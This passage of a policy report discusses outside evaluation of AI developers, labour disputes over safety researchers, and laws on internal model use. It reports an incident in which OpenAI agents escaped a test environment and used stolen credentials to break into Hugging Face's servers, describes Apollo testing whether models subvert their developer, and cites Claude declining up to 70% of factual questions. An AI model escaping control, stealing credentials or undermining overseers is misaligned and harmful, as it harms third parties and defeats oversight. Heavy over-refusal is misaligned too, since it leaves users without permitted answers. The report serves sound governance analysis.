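OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On November 16, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators receive access according to what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

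Apollo will have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is valuable because it lets an outsider investigate internal use. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess.

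OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or repeat a rumour. But it works badly for problems known mainly through employees' experience. Suppose several engineers tell Apollo that managers rush safety reviews, but no document records it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but readers might never learn what it was.

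The arrangement with Goodfire is harder to count as an outside check. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. The work may improve the models a great deal, but a consultant who helps fix a product is poorly placed to judge afterwards whether it is safe.

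### When developers test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another kind of outside check. Each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. To make testing easier, each company relaxed some of the usual safeguards on its own models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each found some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual errors. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

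A competitor has the expertise and computing power that most outsiders lack, and it gains nothing from overlooking a rival's faults. But it would like the rival to look worse, unless both expect to keep evaluating each other's models, in which case each has a reason to be lenient. Both might also prefer not to publish findings that would bring regulation on the whole industry.

The comparison had technical limits too. Each company knew how to get better results from its own models than from the other's, and had designed its tests around faults it had already seen in its own. Anthropic also used Claude models to run and score many of its tests, so self-preference bias could have affected the comparison. The exchange covered public models, so it couldn't show how either company used its unreleased ones, and few companies would give a direct competitor the access needed to find out.

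### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on insiders who will talk to them, so OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, matters for outside review. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the background was an incident OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

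OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it has not explained publicly what the information was or what the three did with it.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reports being told that the dismissal was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers say in their letter that Balesni carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement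 about safety inside the company.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can apply a legitimate confidentiality rule to someone who was also raising safety concerns, and employees can break a rule while sincerely believing they shared only what their job required. METR's published report doesn't resolve the question, because the dispute is about how people communicated, not whether OpenAI allowed the investigation.

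Whoever is right, other employees are safest saying little if they can't tell which conversation with an evaluator could get them fired. OpenAI's later terms with Apollo control what Apollo may publish from conversations, but an evaluator also needs employees to be willing to talk. It would help if developers stated in writing, in advance, what staff may tell an approved evaluator and promised not to punish anyone for following that rule.

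### What the law requires for internal use

Most duties in AI law begin when a company offers a model to other people, so a developer that uses a powerful model only internally can avoid many of them. However, California, New York and the European Union each cover internal use to some extent.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law that most directly covers developers' use of their own models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use,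 every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

SB 53 doesn't require an outsider to check the assessment. The developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties, and disclose in its report on a newly released model how far outside evaluators were involved, but it chooses those evaluators itself. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employee protection may be the most useful of these measures for models used internally, because outsiders often won't know that such a model exists.

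Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53. The amended version is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. With its own staff, the office could eventually question a developer's assessment instead of merely filing it, but not before 2027.

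The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is unclear how far this exclusion covers a model that writes code for the next commercial model. A company could argue that the work is internal research, but a regulator could reply that the company's products depend on it.

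The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, but it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to assess serious risks from their most capable models throughout each model's life, including during development, and to send the EU's AI Office a report before release. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is information outsiders need when a developer both builds and uses the model it evaluates.

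Signatories to the code must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators despite trying. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. But a developer has to send its report to the AI Office only when it is about to release the model, and its staff may have used the model for months by then. The developer may not have to report at all on a model it never puts on sale.

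### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a US law that would address internal use much earlier. Leading developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

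The waiting period would reduce the lead a developer gains from internal use. In the earlier example, a company that waited 60 to 90 days would lose 12 to 18 days' worth of progress at its old rate. A company that waits alone loses that time to its rivals, but a law would make all leading developers wait. It would also give evaluators a fixed period to work, instead of the few days some have had. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. This is a useful start, but a company can shorten a period it sets for itself when a competitor releases something better.

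Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The charge has some force, because an equal wait for everyone would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top, and a rich company can more easily afford the fixed costs of hosting evaluators. Smaller developers would have less to fear if the law covered only the most powerful models, as Amodei intends, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still face those costs.

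The plan could be effective even though Amodei has an interest in it. The waiting period would restrict Anthropic's own use of its strongest models, and evaluators would have a more secure position than METR has now. Who would benefit from the law depends on its details. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if developers chose and paid their evaluators than if a public body assigned them and a levy on all leading developers covered the cost.

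Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Any law would probably have to wait for the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Anthropic plans to publish a more detailed proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should fund them and how to keep them independent.
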